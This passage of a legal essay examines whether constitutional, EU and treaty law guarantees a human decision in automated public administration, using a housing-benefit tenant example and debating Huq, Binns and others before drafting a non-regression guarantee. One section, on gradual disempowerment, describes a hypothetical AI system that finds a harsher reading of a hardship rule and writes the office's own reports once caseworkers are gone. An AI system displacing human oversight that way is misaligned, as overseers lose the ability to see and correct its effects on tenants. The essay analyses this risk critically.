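The deputies who brought the case wanted a stricter test, under which parliament could not remove old guarantees without suitable replacements. A case file of the Conseil constitutionnel lists a 1984 decision, also about the press, first under its heading for this "ratchet effect" theory. That decision held that parliament could regulate the freedom of the press only to make it more effective or to reconcile it with other constitutional rules. The 1986 doctrine is closer to a floor than a ratchet, because parliament can reduce protection as long as it doesn't leave a constitutional requirement unprotected.

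So the doctrine helps the tenant only if some constitutional requirement stands behind the safeguard that parliament wants to remove. For the 2018 conditions, the position is probably this:

| Condition | Constitutional requirement behind it | Could an ordinary statute remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and explanation | Access to administrative documents; an effective right to go to court | It could restrict them, but hardly abolish them |
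| Appeal that software alone may not decide | No specific one | Yes, if a court can still review the decision |
| No sensitive data | Respect for private life; equality | Partly, with proportionate safeguards |
| No uncontrolled self-learning systems | The prime minister's power to make regulations | Not completely |

Access to documents has the clearest basis. In 2020, the Conseil constitutionnel derived a right to it from Article 15 of the 1789 Declaration, which lets society hold public officials to account. Parliament may limit the right in the general interest if the limit is proportionate.

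In the same case, the Conseil gave human assessment some constitutional weight. It allowed universities to keep part of their selection methods secret partly because people had to assess each application. A parliament that made selection both secret and fully automated would lose that justification. But human assessment was only one factor, and the explanatory note quotes a finding by the Cour des comptes, the national audit court, that the committees were working in an increasingly automated way.

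The bill on €50 disputes would therefore probably survive in France. The tenant would lose her appeal to an official, but she would keep the right to know how the software had reached its result and to challenge that result before a judge. Her lawyer could argue that this right is of little use to her because nobody sues over €40 a month. That argument might persuade the Conseil if a lawsuit were expensive, but the obvious remedy would then be to make going to court cheaper.

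French constitutional review also becomes much weaker where EU law leaves parliament no choice. In 2018, the Conseil could review how parliament had used an option in the GDPR. If an EU regulation itself required an automated decision in precise terms, the Conseil would intervene only if this violated a rule inherent in France's constitutional identity. It first recognised such a rule in 2021, when it held that the state may not hand general police powers involving public force to private parties. That rule concerns who may use force, which is quite different from who may calculate a housing benefit.

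### The EU Charter

Only the EU legislature, not a national parliament, can repeal Article 22 of the GDPR, and it would still have to respect the Charter of Fundamental Rights. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the CJEU declared an entire directive invalid under the Charter because it required telecoms companies to store data about practically everyone's communications. The Charter also binds national parliaments when they authorise automated decisions under the GDPR.

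If the EU repealed Article 22 tomorrow, four articles of the Charter would matter most:

- Article 8 protects personal data. Processing must be fair, have a specified purpose and rest on consent or another legitimate basis laid down by law. People may see and correct their data, and an independent authority must supervise compliance.
- Article 41 gives people a right to good administration, which includes impartial and fair treatment within a reasonable time, a hearing, access to their file and reasons for a decision.
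- Article 47 guarantees an effective remedy before an independent and impartial tribunal to anyone whose rights under EU law have been violated.
- Article 52(1) allows limits on Charter rights only if a law provides for them. The limits must respect the essence of the right and be necessary and proportionate to an aim that the EU recognises.

None of the four mentions automated decisions. Article 41, which sounds the most promising for our tenant, covers only the "institutions, bodies, offices and agencies of the Union". In *YS and Others* (2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits wanted to see the legal analysis in their files. The CJEU held that they could not rely on Article 41 against the Dutch authorities.

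The reason for this limit is historical. The EU's administration had no general code of procedure, so judges developed standards for it case by case, and the Charter turned these into a right. The member states had their own rules of administrative procedure and did not give the EU authority over that subject.

However, the CJEU also treats good administration as a general principle of EU law, which national authorities must follow when they apply EU law. This principle would help the tenant only in part, because her claim to the benefit comes from a national statute. It might cover how the office uses her data but not the rest of the decision.

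Even where the principle applies, an authority can comply with it without having a human make the decision. Galetta and Hofmann argue that automated systems can meet its requirements if a legal basis specifies in some detail what the system may do and decisions come with detailed reasons. They also think that good administration and similar principles may sometimes require an authority to automate. For example, an office with an eight-month backlog of simple claims is hardly deciding them within a reasonable time, and software could clear the backlog in a day.

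Article 47 guarantees access to a court, but not a decision by a human official. It would stop a parliament from barring court challenges to automated decisions in matters that EU law covers. It also supports a right to reasons, because a person can hardly contest an automated refusal in court without knowing the reasons for it. But the bill on €50 disputes still allows people to go to court, so it would probably comply with Article 47 too.

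The tenant's remaining argument is based on data protection. Software that uses her data to make decisions about her affects her rights under Article 8, so the law permitting it must satisfy Article 52(1). Human review is probably not part of the essence of data protection. When the CJEU has considered that essence, it has looked at matters such as data security and limits on the purposes of processing. The tenant would therefore have to show that deciding without any human review is disproportionate.

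### When the Charter does require a person

The best support for that argument is *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), a June 2022 judgment. Under an EU directive, airlines send passenger records to a unit in each member state. Software compares the records with databases and with criteria meant to identify possible terrorists and serious criminals. A Belgian human-rights organisation challenged the Belgian law that implemented the directive.

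The CJEU upheld the directive, but only after interpreting it narrowly in light of the Charter. It held that a person must individually review every match before the authorities take any measure against the passenger. According to Commission figures the court cited, human reviewers found that at least five out of six people the software matched in 2018 and 2019 were false positives. Reviewers need clear and objective criteria, and if their result differs from the software's, the authorities must follow the reviewers.

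The judges also excluded self-learning systems that work without human intervention or review, because the directive calls for "pre-determined" criteria and these systems change their criteria while in use. They also reasoned that such systems may be so opaque that nobody can tell why a passenger was matched, which could deprive the passenger of the effective remedy that Article 47 guarantees.

The case against repeal depends partly on whether these requirements come from the directive or from the Charter. The directive already required human review and used the word "pre-determined", and the EU legislature could delete both. Little might then remain to limit self-learning systems, especially as Galetta and Hofmann doubt that the remark about them was essential to the judgment. The concern about opacity would survive because it rests on Article 47 of the Charter, but an authority could try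 to meet it by using a model whose results can be explained.

If a legislature removed the requirement of human review, the courts would probably still impose it, at least for security screening. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the CJEU considered a French law that let the intelligence services analyse phone and internet data automatically to detect terrorist threats. The EU directive in that case did not require a human to check the results, but the court held that a person had to re-examine any positive result before the authorities acted against someone, because automated analysis has a margin of error. It had reached the same conclusion in 2017, in an opinion on a planned agreement with Canada about passenger data.

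This protection is stronger than the human intervention on request that SCHUFA requires, because an air passenger gets human review beforehand without having to ask. She may never know that the software matched her.

This reasoning could sometimes apply to a benefits office. Suppose the office runs a fraud model on all 10,000 of its tenants and automatically stops payments to the 120 with the highest scores. If the model is wrong as often as the passenger software was, 100 of the 120 are innocent. Like the airline system, the model searches the data of many people who have given no cause for suspicion, makes frequent mistakes and has serious effects. A court could well require an official to look at each case before the payments stop. This extension is plausible but not certain, because the security cases involve secret surveillance, which interferes more seriously with people's rights.

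This argument for a human does not extend to the housing-benefit formula, which uses data that the tenant expects the office to use and calculates the same result every time. The formula got her holiday payment wrong, but a letter setting out the income it had counted, together with access to a court, might be enough to make the interference proportionate. The argument weakens as a system becomes more accurate and transparent.

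The European Parliament and the Council could therefore repeal Article 22 for simple, well-explained calculations by an ordinary vote, and let each member state decide whether an official reconsiders them. They could not remove all human review of error-prone screening with serious consequences. The AI Act's oversight duties have even weaker protection from higher law, because no Charter article mentions oversight of machines, and the legislature postponed those duties without difficulty in 2026.

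### Does EU law forbid a step backwards?

EU law prohibits a member state from amending its laws in a way that reduces the protection of the rule of law. The CJEU established this rule against regression in *Repubblika* (C-896/19), decided in April 2021. Repubblika, a Maltese civil-society organisation, had challenged the way Malta appoints judges because the prime minister had a large say in it. Respect for the rule of law is a condition of joining the EU, and a member state must keep respecting it to enjoy its rights under the treaties.

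Malta won the case. In 2016, twelve years after joining the EU, it had set up a committee to assess candidates for judicial office, and the CJEU found that this tended to strengthen the independence of judges. In July 2021, the court applied the same rule against Poland's disciplinary regime for judges.

If a human decision on a benefit claim were part of the rule of law, *Repubblika* would stop a member state from abolishing it. A 2020 EU regulation on protecting the EU budget defines the rule of law as including legality, legal certainty, effective judicial protection, the separation of powers, equality before the law and a ban on arbitrary executive power. The ban on arbitrary power supports this argument best, because a refusal that nobody can explain is arbitrary, whether a person or software produced it. But a published formula is less arbitrary than the Dutch official's decision that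 a student with a car could pay for his own education, so replacing officials with software does not in itself reduce protection against arbitrary power.

The judgment is also narrower than its general statement suggests. The CJEU said that member states must prevent any regression in their laws on the organisation of justice and must not adopt rules that undermine the independence of judges, but an official who reconsiders a housing-benefit decision is not a judge. A bill that also barred the tenant from going to court would be much closer to what the CJEU had in mind, though Article 47 of the Charter might already prevent that.

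It is also unclear which earlier level of protection a new law should be compared with. For Malta, the judges could compare the 2016 reform with the rules in force when Malta joined in 2004. France was a founding member in 1958, twenty years before it had any rule on automated decisions. If the baseline is the level of protection at the date of membership, France could abolish every such rule without falling below it. If any later improvement raises the baseline, the French law of 2018 may itself have been a regression, since it lifted a ban on automated administrative decisions. Nothing in *Repubblika* suggests that the judges wanted to reopen that kind of choice.

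The rule also binds only the member states, so it would not stop the EU from weakening the GDPR or the AI Act. For ordinary administrative decisions, *Repubblika* currently places almost no restriction on parliaments. But it does establish that EU law can contain a non-regression rule that no treaty article expressly states, and a future court could build on that.

### International treaties

Convention 108 is the Council of Europe's 1981 data-protection treaty, which a 2018 protocol modernises. Article 9 of the new version gives everyone a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing "without having his or her views taken into consideration". It also lets people ask for the reasoning behind data processing when an authority applies the results to them.

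The wording requires someone to consider the person's views, but doesn't state that a human must take the decision or even that the "someone" must be human, although it is hard to see how anything else could consider a view. The right also does not apply if a law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards. Article 22 of the GDPR has the same exception, but the SCHUFA judgment, which explains what the safeguards must include, interprets the GDPR and not this right.

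The protocol needs 38 ratifications to enter into force among the states that have accepted it, and was still a few short at the end of 2025. Its effect on a parliament will then depend on the country. In France, treaties rank above statutes. The Conseil constitutionnel noted in 2018 that the ordinary and administrative courts are responsible for checking statutes against the country's European commitments, so a French judge could set aside a later statute that ignored Article 9. In Britain, courts would have to apply such a statute even if it breached the treaty.

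The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature in September 2024. The EU, Britain and the United States signed it on the first day. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, and was not in force at the end of 2025.

This convention requires governments to ensure that people have effective procedural safeguards when an AI system significantly affects their human rights, but it contains no right to a human decision. The official explanatory report mentions human review as an example of a safeguard, but a government could choose others, such as a detailed explanation and access to court. The convention also lets governments give people more protection than it requires, but does not stop them from later removing the extra protection. Like the AI Act, it covers only AI systems, so the housing-benefit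 formula would probably fall outside it.

A parliament could pass the bill on €50 disputes without breaching either treaty, as long as the statute still gave the tenant some other way to put her case.

### Digital integrity in Switzerland

Some Swiss cantons have put a right to "digital integrity" into their constitutions. Geneva was the first, in June 2023, when over 90% of voters approved it. Its article protects people against abusive processing of their data and gives them a right to security online, to be forgotten and to an offline life. It does not mention decisions by machines. The right to an offline life may let a tenant apply on paper, but the office could still scan her form and let software refuse her application.

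Neuchâtel's voters approved a right to digital integrity in November 2024, also by over 90%. In Zurich, the Pirate Party launched a popular initiative for such a right. Its text has the most explicit wording on machines, listing a right not to be judged by a machine ("nicht von einer Maschine beurteilt zu werden").

Of the texts considered here, the Zurich proposal comes closest to a constitutional right to a human decision, but it leaves open what "judged" covers. A model that predicts whether a tenant will fall into arrears judges her in any ordinary sense, while a formula that multiplies her rent by 0.80 arguably does not. The proposal also does not specify whether a person must take the decision or only confirm it, so confirmation by the clerk with 90 seconds per file might be enough.

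Voters in a Swiss canton must approve every amendment to its constitution, so the cantonal parliament could not by itself remove a constitutional right to a human decision. But federal law prevails over cantonal law, so the federal parliament could still authorise automated decisions in the fields it regulates, such as old-age pensions.

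## Are there good reasons to insist on a human decision?

There are good reasons to insist on a human decision in some cases, mainly where the law leaves the outcome open, but they don't justify requiring one for every decision a public authority makes. A separate argument is that people should keep running public administration even if machines decide individual cases better. Individual rights do little to support that argument.

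### Facts that no rule anticipated

A tenant facing eviction may be two months behind on rent because she paid for her brother's funeral, a reason that no form covers. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, discusses individual justice, the idea that an authority should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice.

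*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019), an earlier paper by Binns, traces the idea of justice in the particular case to Aristotle, who thought that general terms cannot always settle questions about human behaviour correctly. German lawyers call this idea *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*. On this view, an office that automates its decisions should keep a caseworker available to look at information the algorithm does not use and weigh mitigating circumstances.

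Binns sees a tension between individual justice and consistency. If one official pays €150 because of the funeral and a colleague pays nothing to another tenant in the same position, the second tenant has reason to complain, even if both officials thought hard about their cases. He also warns that some people may be more likely to get human judgment than others. For instance, an office might send a file to a caseworker only when the software's confidence is low. A tenant whose file looks ordinary would then never get a caseworker, even if the file is missing the fact that matters.

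In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the American law professor Huq (2020) makes the more basic objection that good human judgment often relies on generalisations too. An official who believes the funeral story is probably drawing on other tenants she has met. But she can notice that her usual assumptions don't fit and ask for the undertaker's bill. This ability matters a great deal in deciding on the hardship supplement, but hardly at all in multiplying a rent by 0.80.

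Huq accepts that generalisations are a problem when an authority wants to establish what someone did. He adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, can reasonably guess that the screen is blue, while a friend who walks past sees that it is. Only the friend's belief depends on what the screen shows.

If an office stops a tenant's payments because 90% of people with her profile have lied, it is in the owner's position, since it would have stopped them even if she had been honest. Huq worries that such a penalty cannot deter anyone, and he thinks the interest in deterrence belongs to the state, not the tenant. That seems too narrow, because an honest tenant has an obvious complaint of her own. But her complaint is about the evidence, and software could check her bank statements as well as an official could.

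### Judgment by someone who could be in her place

People sometimes catch errors that machines miss, but Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect this reason for keeping humans involved to "wear thin" as technology improves. They offer a reason that does not depend on who makes fewer mistakes. They argue that in a democracy, the people who make decisions should also be subject to decisions of that kind. A juror who convicts someone could one day be the defendant, and knowing this affects how she judges. They suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors once robots can also be defendants.

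Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that this reversibility is a formal ideal that serves other ends, which AI judges might achieve differently. If the aim is to prevent needless harshness, for example, a carefully tested system might do better than a tired juror.

In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that reversible roles make mercy possible, and that mercy cannot be automated even in principle. A program could cancel every tenth debt, but as they understand mercy, it would not be showing any. Huq had already objected that mercy is a poor foundation for a right because nobody is entitled to it. His objection is stronger against a right that an individual could enforce than against a duty on the state to keep someone in a position to be merciful.

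The argument is also somewhat weaker for officials than for jurors. Jurors come from the general public and serve for one case, whereas a benefits official has a steady salary and may never have been behind with her rent. She could still lose her job and apply for the same benefit, which software could not. But where the statute allows only one outcome, as with our tenant's €40, she cannot show mercy, whatever she has lived through.

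### Someone who has to answer

Recent American proposals mostly regulate AI through general measures that apply before anyone complains. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) want to add an individual right to contest AI decisions. They model it on due process, the American constitutional principle that the state must use fair procedures when it takes something important from a person. With that right, our tenant could object that €150 of her income was holiday pay, and the office would have to address her objection.

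A right to contest a decision does not guarantee human review, because a second program could consider the objection. It supports a right to a human reviewer only if the reviewer must also be answerable, meaning that others can question the reviewer's reasons and hold the reviewer responsible for them. A program does not meet this condition, because it can produce reasons but nobody can discipline it for bad ones.

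However, the office remains answerable whether an official or a program handles the appeal, because a court can annul the refusal and order the office to pay. Few people sue over €40 a month, though, so for most tenants the internal review is the last one. Running the same software again would probably repeat the mistake. The tenant therefore needs a reviewer who is independent of the first decision and has a reason to take her objection seriously. An official can be that reviewer if they have enough time and do more than confirm refusals.

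### Huq's case against the right

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq considers four groups of justifications for such a right and rejects them all. The introduction retells the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq finds the case troubling but thinks it misleads people. Every system makes mistakes, so he would ask whether the system as a whole was flawed and whether adding humans would reduce the total number of errors.

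Huq thinks it would often increase them, and calls human review that does so "undue process". His main example is American sentencing. In 2005, the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines non-binding, which gave judges more discretion to depart from what he describes as a very elementary algorithm. Differences between judges then rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. He also cites two studies in which probation officers made risk predictions less accurate by overriding them.

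The sentencing figures show that judges became less consistent, but not that they became less accurate, because there is no correct sentence length to compare their decisions with. The probation studies are better evidence on accuracy, but they concern predictions of future crime, whereas the official in our housing-benefit office only has to find out what a payment was for.

Huq doubts that limiting human review to people who appeal would solve the problem, because the people who appeal may not be the ones the system wronged. In *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, published in Psyche, he imagines wealthy parents who appeal against low grades that their children deserved. The same problem could arise in a benefits office. Suppose its software refuses 1,000 tenants, 100 of them wrongly. Thirty of the 100 appeal, and so do 120 of the 900 it refused correctly. Officials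 correct 24 of the 30 mistakes but also wrongly grant benefits to 30 of the 120. The number of wrong decisions rises from 100 to 106, made up of 76 uncorrected refusals and 30 wrongful grants.

However, the total is now made up of 76 wrong refusals and 30 wrong payments. If refusing someone the money for her rent is twice as bad as paying someone too much, the harm has fallen from 200 to 182. Huq points out that wrong payments have victims too, because the money could have gone to someone in need. How much weight each kind of mistake deserves is therefore a political question. The result also depends on how easily officials can check what people tell them. In disputes like our tenant's, an official can check holiday pay against a payslip in a minute, so there would be far fewer than 30 wrong payments.

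Huq also argues that new facts cannot help where the law applies a closed rule. A driver who exceeds a speed limit of 50 miles per hour gains nothing by explaining that the road was empty. But the tenant pointed out that the office had applied the rule on regular income to the wrong number; she did not ask for an exception to the rule.

Huq prefers to correct such mistakes by fixing the system. The office could add a question about one-off payments to its form, which would help every tenant instead of only those who appeal. This is clearly better once somebody knows the question is missing. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* notes that a challenge to a single decision can uncover an error that affects many others. An audit could also find the missing question, but the auditor would have to think of checking for holiday pay, which the tenant already knows about.

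Huq argues that dignity can be a reason to prefer an automated decision. A person who goes before an official has to reveal her problems to a powerful stranger who may dislike her. People on welfare often experience stigma, and some may prefer an impersonal program. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, a review of Huq's article, goes further and suggests that the public may eventually call for AI to make government decisions.

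Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a human one. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry performance standards. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality, though he admits the details need more work. This right might be hard for one person to use. The tenant can prove she received holiday pay, but she has no access to the data that would show how often the software makes mistakes.

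Huq would exclude machines from decisions where there is nothing measurable to predict and from decisions with an ethical component. The hardship supplement probably falls under that exclusion, so he and Binns would both keep a caseworker for it, but Huq's reason is what machines cannot do, while Binns's is what the tenant is owed.

### Delay, inconsistency and prejudice

In 2018, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to human decisions and found defective pipes at a far lower rate, as Huq reports. Anyone who insists on a human decision has to accept that it will sometimes produce worse results, as it did in Flint.

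A human decision can also come too late. If software could pay a hardship supplement within a day and a caseworker needs six weeks, a tenant may lose her home while she waits for someone to consider her case individually. The office can avoid some of this delay by letting software approve claims and requiring a human decision only for refusals.

Human decisions are also less individual than their defenders tend to assume. According to *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), simple decision trees using a few cues can accurately model judges' bail decisions. If a judge mostly looks at two or three facts, defendants get little of the individual attention that justifies having a judge. The same paper gives a reason to keep judges anyway, since they can depart from the pattern when the data contain an error or the case is unusual. A model that predicts most of their decisions correctly may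 still get those cases wrong.

Prejudice is a more serious drawback, as the Dutch officials showed when they gave a girl a smaller student grant because she could sew. Responding to the argument that human flaws justify automating decisions, Solove and Matsumi (2024) write that automated decisions often rely too much on what can be counted, which changes the nature of the decision. "Is this tenant about to lose her home?" might become "How many months behind on rent is she?", which is easier to answer without prejudice but is a different question. Solove and Matsumi don't regard human review as an easy solution either.

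### Does the accuracy argument hold for the AI of 2026?

Huq wrote about systems that learn from past cases to predict one defined outcome, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. A language model of 2026 can process the tenant's letter, flag that holiday pay may not be regular income and generate a request for a payslip. This weakens the claim that only a person can take in a fact that nobody planned for. It also weakens the objection that automated decisions ignore whatever cannot be counted, since language models can process a letter about a funeral.

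The same development undermines Huq's own limits on automation. In 2020 he could exclude machines from ethical decisions on technical grounds, because a system needed a fully specified goal. A language model will answer whether a funeral counts as hardship, and give reasons, even if nobody has specified what hardship means. Anyone who still wants a person to decide that question needs a moral or political argument, and Huq considered such arguments too weak to support a right to a human decision.

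None of this proves that language models decide such cases well. The studies that Huq relies on compare people with scores, so they cannot settle the question. A better test would use, say, 600 old hardship files. Two experienced caseworkers and the model would each decide every file separately. If the caseworkers agreed with each other on 70% of the files, and the model also agreed with each of them on 70%, its decisions would be about as close to theirs as theirs are to each other's. The test would not show whether any of the three was right, because there is no correct answer to check against when the statute leaves the outcome open.

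Huq's idea of calibration is also harder to apply to a model that writes its findings in words. If a scoring tool assigns each of 200 tenants a 30% risk of losing their home, the office can later check whether about 60 did. A finding such as "the applicant has not shown sufficient hardship" includes no probability to compare with outcomes.

The pattern of mistakes also matters. If 40 officials misunderstand a new rule, they will probably do so in different ways, and colleagues will correct some of them. If every office uses the same model, it may make the same error in everyone's case. Huq would answer that an authority can correct a central system once for the whole country but has to retrain 40 officials one at a time. This is true, provided that people who understand the rule are still there to notice the error.

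Better AI will therefore weaken the argument that humans are needed to get the right result. It will have little effect on the arguments about mercy and answerability, because those don't depend on people making fewer mistakes than AI.

### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) is about whole societies rather than individual cases. It argues that people could lose their influence over important systems, such as the economy and the state, without a sudden leap in AI capabilities or a hostile machine. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on human participation. If AI makes that participation unnecessary, ordinary incentives may lead institutions to stop serving people. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in an existential catastrophe, and they call for international coordination and major social interventions,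 so a rule about benefits offices would be at most a small part of the remedy.

In administration, the process might begin with a minister who wants to cut housing spending. The office's AI system finds a reading of the hardship clause that saves 15%. More families are evicted as a result, though nobody has broken a rule or wished them harm. Caseworkers would once have told their managers about the evictions, but the caseworkers have gone, and the same system now writes the monthly report.

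To get from this general worry to a reserved role for people in administration, one needs at least five premises:

| Premise | Support |
|---|---|
| Public institutions serve people partly because they depend on their work and cooperation | Plausible, but hard to separate from the effect of elections and courts |
| AI can replace most of that work in administration | Strong for routine decisions, such as Dutch student grants |
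| Elections, parliaments and courts would not make up for the loss | Largely untested, and the most disputed |
| Officials who decide cases use their position to protect the public | Mixed |
| A legal rule can keep them deciding in practice | Weak so far, because required reviews often become nominal |

The Dutch grants also give a reason not to conclude too much from this argument. Officials stopped deciding those cases forty years ago, but the Netherlands kept paying students, parliament still made the rules, and courts still corrected the software. A defender of the argument would reply that people still staffed the rest of the Dutch state at the time, so the example does not show what happens when software does most of the work everywhere, which no country has tried yet.

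*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and a similar scenario, observes that such accounts assume AI will progress without interruption while people gradually lose power. People may not let this happen so smoothly. Flint's residents, for example, made their city give up a tool that worked, which was a poor decision about pipes but showed that the public could still overrule a machine.

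Officials' own record is the most troubling evidence for anyone who wants to reserve a role for them. Staff in Allegheny County corrected many of their algorithm's errors, but many Robodebt employees let wrong debt notices through. Although officials can refuse to carry out a harmful policy, they often haven't done so.

Human officials do slow the state down, however. Huq notes that relying only on machines makes it cheaper for the state to use its powers. Suppose an official must spend two hours on a case before the office can stop a tenant's payments. Four full-time officials can then stop at most 75 payments a week, while software could stop 5,000 overnight. A government that wanted to act against thousands of people would have to hire staff, which costs money and attracts attention. This constraint holds even if the officials are neither wise nor brave, so it is a stronger reason to require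 a human decision than trust in their judgment. The requirement would delay good policies too, so it is better suited to decisions to stop payments than to decisions to grant them.

### What individual rights leave out

Giving each person a right to a human decision may not keep the administration as a whole under human control. Huq sympathises with the concern about an imbalance of power but thinks it takes "heroic assumptions" to expect scattered individuals to correct it by using their rights. He draws a comparison with criminal procedure in the United States, where half a century of individual rights has done little to limit the state because the state finds other ways to exert influence.

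Arithmetic supports him. An office might make 50,000 automated decisions a year, of which 10,000 are refusals. If 1,000 people appeal and an official spends a generous 40 minutes on each case, the appeals take about 670 hours, less than half of one person's working year. The office could therefore give a human to everyone who wanted one with only a part-time official. As the software improves, fewer people will appeal, and even that job may disappear.

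People can also give up their rights for good reasons. A tenant who can choose between an automated answer today and a caseworker's answer in six weeks will sensibly take the automated one. If nearly everyone does the same, the office will soon have no experienced caseworkers left, although no tenant chose that result.

Much of what an administration does never becomes a decision about a named person at all:

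- **Drafting general rules.** A language model might write the office's guideline on hardship, which then decides thousands of cases in advance. No tenant can demand a human decision on the guideline itself.
- **Choosing whom to investigate.** A model may select 500 of 10,000 tenants for a fraud check. After SCHUFA, some of them might argue that the selection is already a decision, but many will never learn why the office picked them. The 9,500 others have nothing to contest, even if the model overlooks the worst fraud.
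- **Allocating budgets.** If software recommends moving €2 million from hardship payments to debt collection, every tenant may be worse off, yet the office has not decided anyone's case.
- **Deciding without personal data.** Companies' taxes, road repairs and the order in which a city replaces its water mains can matter a great deal to people, but data-protection law gives no one a right to a human there.

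Rights for groups could close part of this gap. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes several forms of a group right to contest AI systems. A tenants' association could then challenge the hardship guideline or the fraud model without waiting for a member to receive a refusal, but it still could not decide what replaces them. To reserve that choice for people, the law would have to name the tasks that people must do, including those that affect no identifiable person.

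Protecting a person from a bad decision is a different aim from keeping an administration under human direction. Our tenant mainly needs protection, which means accurate software and a reviewer who will look at her payslip. Human direction requires that people can find out what the office is doing and change its aims, and that enough of them know the work to carry out the change. A traffic authority that automates every speeding fine under rules its staff wrote and understand can remain under human direction, even if it treats an individual driver badly. A benefits office with one part-time appeals official may treat every tenant correctly and still have nobody who can tell the minister why hardship payments have fallen by half.

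## How could a non-regression guarantee be written, and would it work on hard cases?

A non-regression guarantee for human decisions can be written in two or three sentences, but choosing what it should protect is difficult. If it protects only the wording of laws, an office can keep its reviewers and triple their workload without violating it. The guarantee could also protect practice, but it would then have to rely on figures that an office can misread or manipulate.

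### What others have proposed

Published proposals would mostly create a right to a human decision, but include little to prevent its later reduction. In November 2025, voters in the canton of Zurich had two versions to choose from, one of which was the Pirate Party's initiative, which included a right not to be judged by a machine. According to Kantonsrat Zürich's *Kantonale Volksinitiative «Für ein Grundrecht auf digitale Integrität»* (2025), the cantonal government thought the initiative's demands were too absolute and would require parallel structures in the administration. It also warned that limiting automation would cost considerably more, though it could not yet estimate how much.

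A committee of the cantonal parliament also found the initiative too absolute. By 8 votes to 7, it backed a counterproposal under which a natural person, not an algorithm alone, would "as a rule" take decisions that restrict constitutional rights. Voters rejected both texts, according to Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich's *Kantonale Volksabstimmung vom 30. November 2025, Feststellung der Rechtskraft der Ergebnisse* (2025). Both texts also covered matters such as offline services and information security, so we can't tell from the result what voters thought about machine decisions.

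The counterproposal would have done little for our tenant. Refusing €40 of housing benefit may not restrict a constitutional right. If it did, the phrase "as a rule" would still allow exceptions, and where no exception applied, nominal review might be enough.

Geneva's digital-policy delegate, Alexander Barclay, argues in Swissinfo's *How Swiss federalism is helping the rise of a new digital right* that technology changes too fast for a rigid, detailed definition of digital integrity. He expects judges to develop the right over time. This may be sensible for a new right, but it creates a problem for a non-regression guarantee. If nobody knows how much protection people have today, a court will struggle to find that a later law has reduced it.

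At the international level, *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision* (Shany, 2023) compares the possible reasons for such a right with the reasons given for recognising new human rights in the past. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *From digital rights to international human rights* explains that this comparison is necessary because the right is hard to derive from existing ones, such as privacy or due process, and so would have to be a new human right. In a white paper on an international AI bill of human rights, Shany recommends starting with informal norms, or "soft law". Soft law could give national drafters some tested wording to borrow, but it can't stop a parliament from abolishing a right.

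### Which decisions, and which human role?

A drafter first has to choose which decisions to protect. National laws already offer several tests, such as discretion or the severity of the effects. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) uses a more demanding idea, the "Non-Delegable Core", which it credits to Engin and Hand. The core consists of governing decisions that are legitimate only if humans have authority over them, and it rests on rights whose violation nobody can adequately remedy afterwards. Refusing a hardship supplement to a tenant who then loses her home might belong to the core, but a €40 mistake that the office repays a month later probably would not.

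A non-regression guarantee can avoid this argument by protecting whatever decisions the law already reserves to humans, but it then has the same gaps as that law. If parliament handed all parking fines to software years ago, the guarantee would not entitle drivers to have a human decide their fines.

The human role is harder to settle. *The right to human decision*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, distinguishes a right to contest an AI decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out in favour of a human decision-maker, and a right to exclude machines entirely from certain decisions. Under the first, an official would review the refusal if the tenant contested it. Under the second, she could ask at the start for an official to decide, and under the third, an official would decide whether or not she asked. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) calls for humans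 to keep the "final say or review" in high-stakes decisions, which leaves open whether an official would be involved before or after the refusal.

An American proposal, *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025), includes a right to refuse to submit to public AI systems that present dominant moral assumptions as neutral. This right suits people who know how a system works and can wait for the alternative, but a tenant who needs rent money by Friday will probably accept the software.

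The guarantee should therefore protect each role separately. Otherwise a legislature could replace an official's decision with an official's review on request, and claim that it has not reduced human authority because a human is still available.

### Compared with what, and with which exceptions?

The reference level can be a date, a text or a measured practice. A date is simple, because the court looks up the law in force on that day, but a government that sees the guarantee coming can automate as much as possible beforehand. A text, such as an annex listing the protected powers, is clearer, but it won't protect any power the drafters forgot to list. Measured practice includes things no statute mentions, such as the time spent on each file, but somebody has to collect the data before the guarantee takes effect.

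The reference level could also rise with every improvement, but a fixed level makes it safer to experiment. Suppose a minister is considering a one-year trial in which every refused tenant gets an interview with an official. If the trial raised the reference level, the minister could not end it without justifying a reduction, and might prefer not to start it.

Next, the drafter must decide whether a government may justify a reduction. France's environmental code is a strict model, allowing only constant improvement in environmental protection, in light of current scientific and technical knowledge. Belgium's constitutional standstill rule allows a substantial reduction if the general interest justifies it. The Belgian model is safer for human decisions, since a strict rule would also forbid automation that everyone affected would welcome.

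### Who may sue, and in which instrument?

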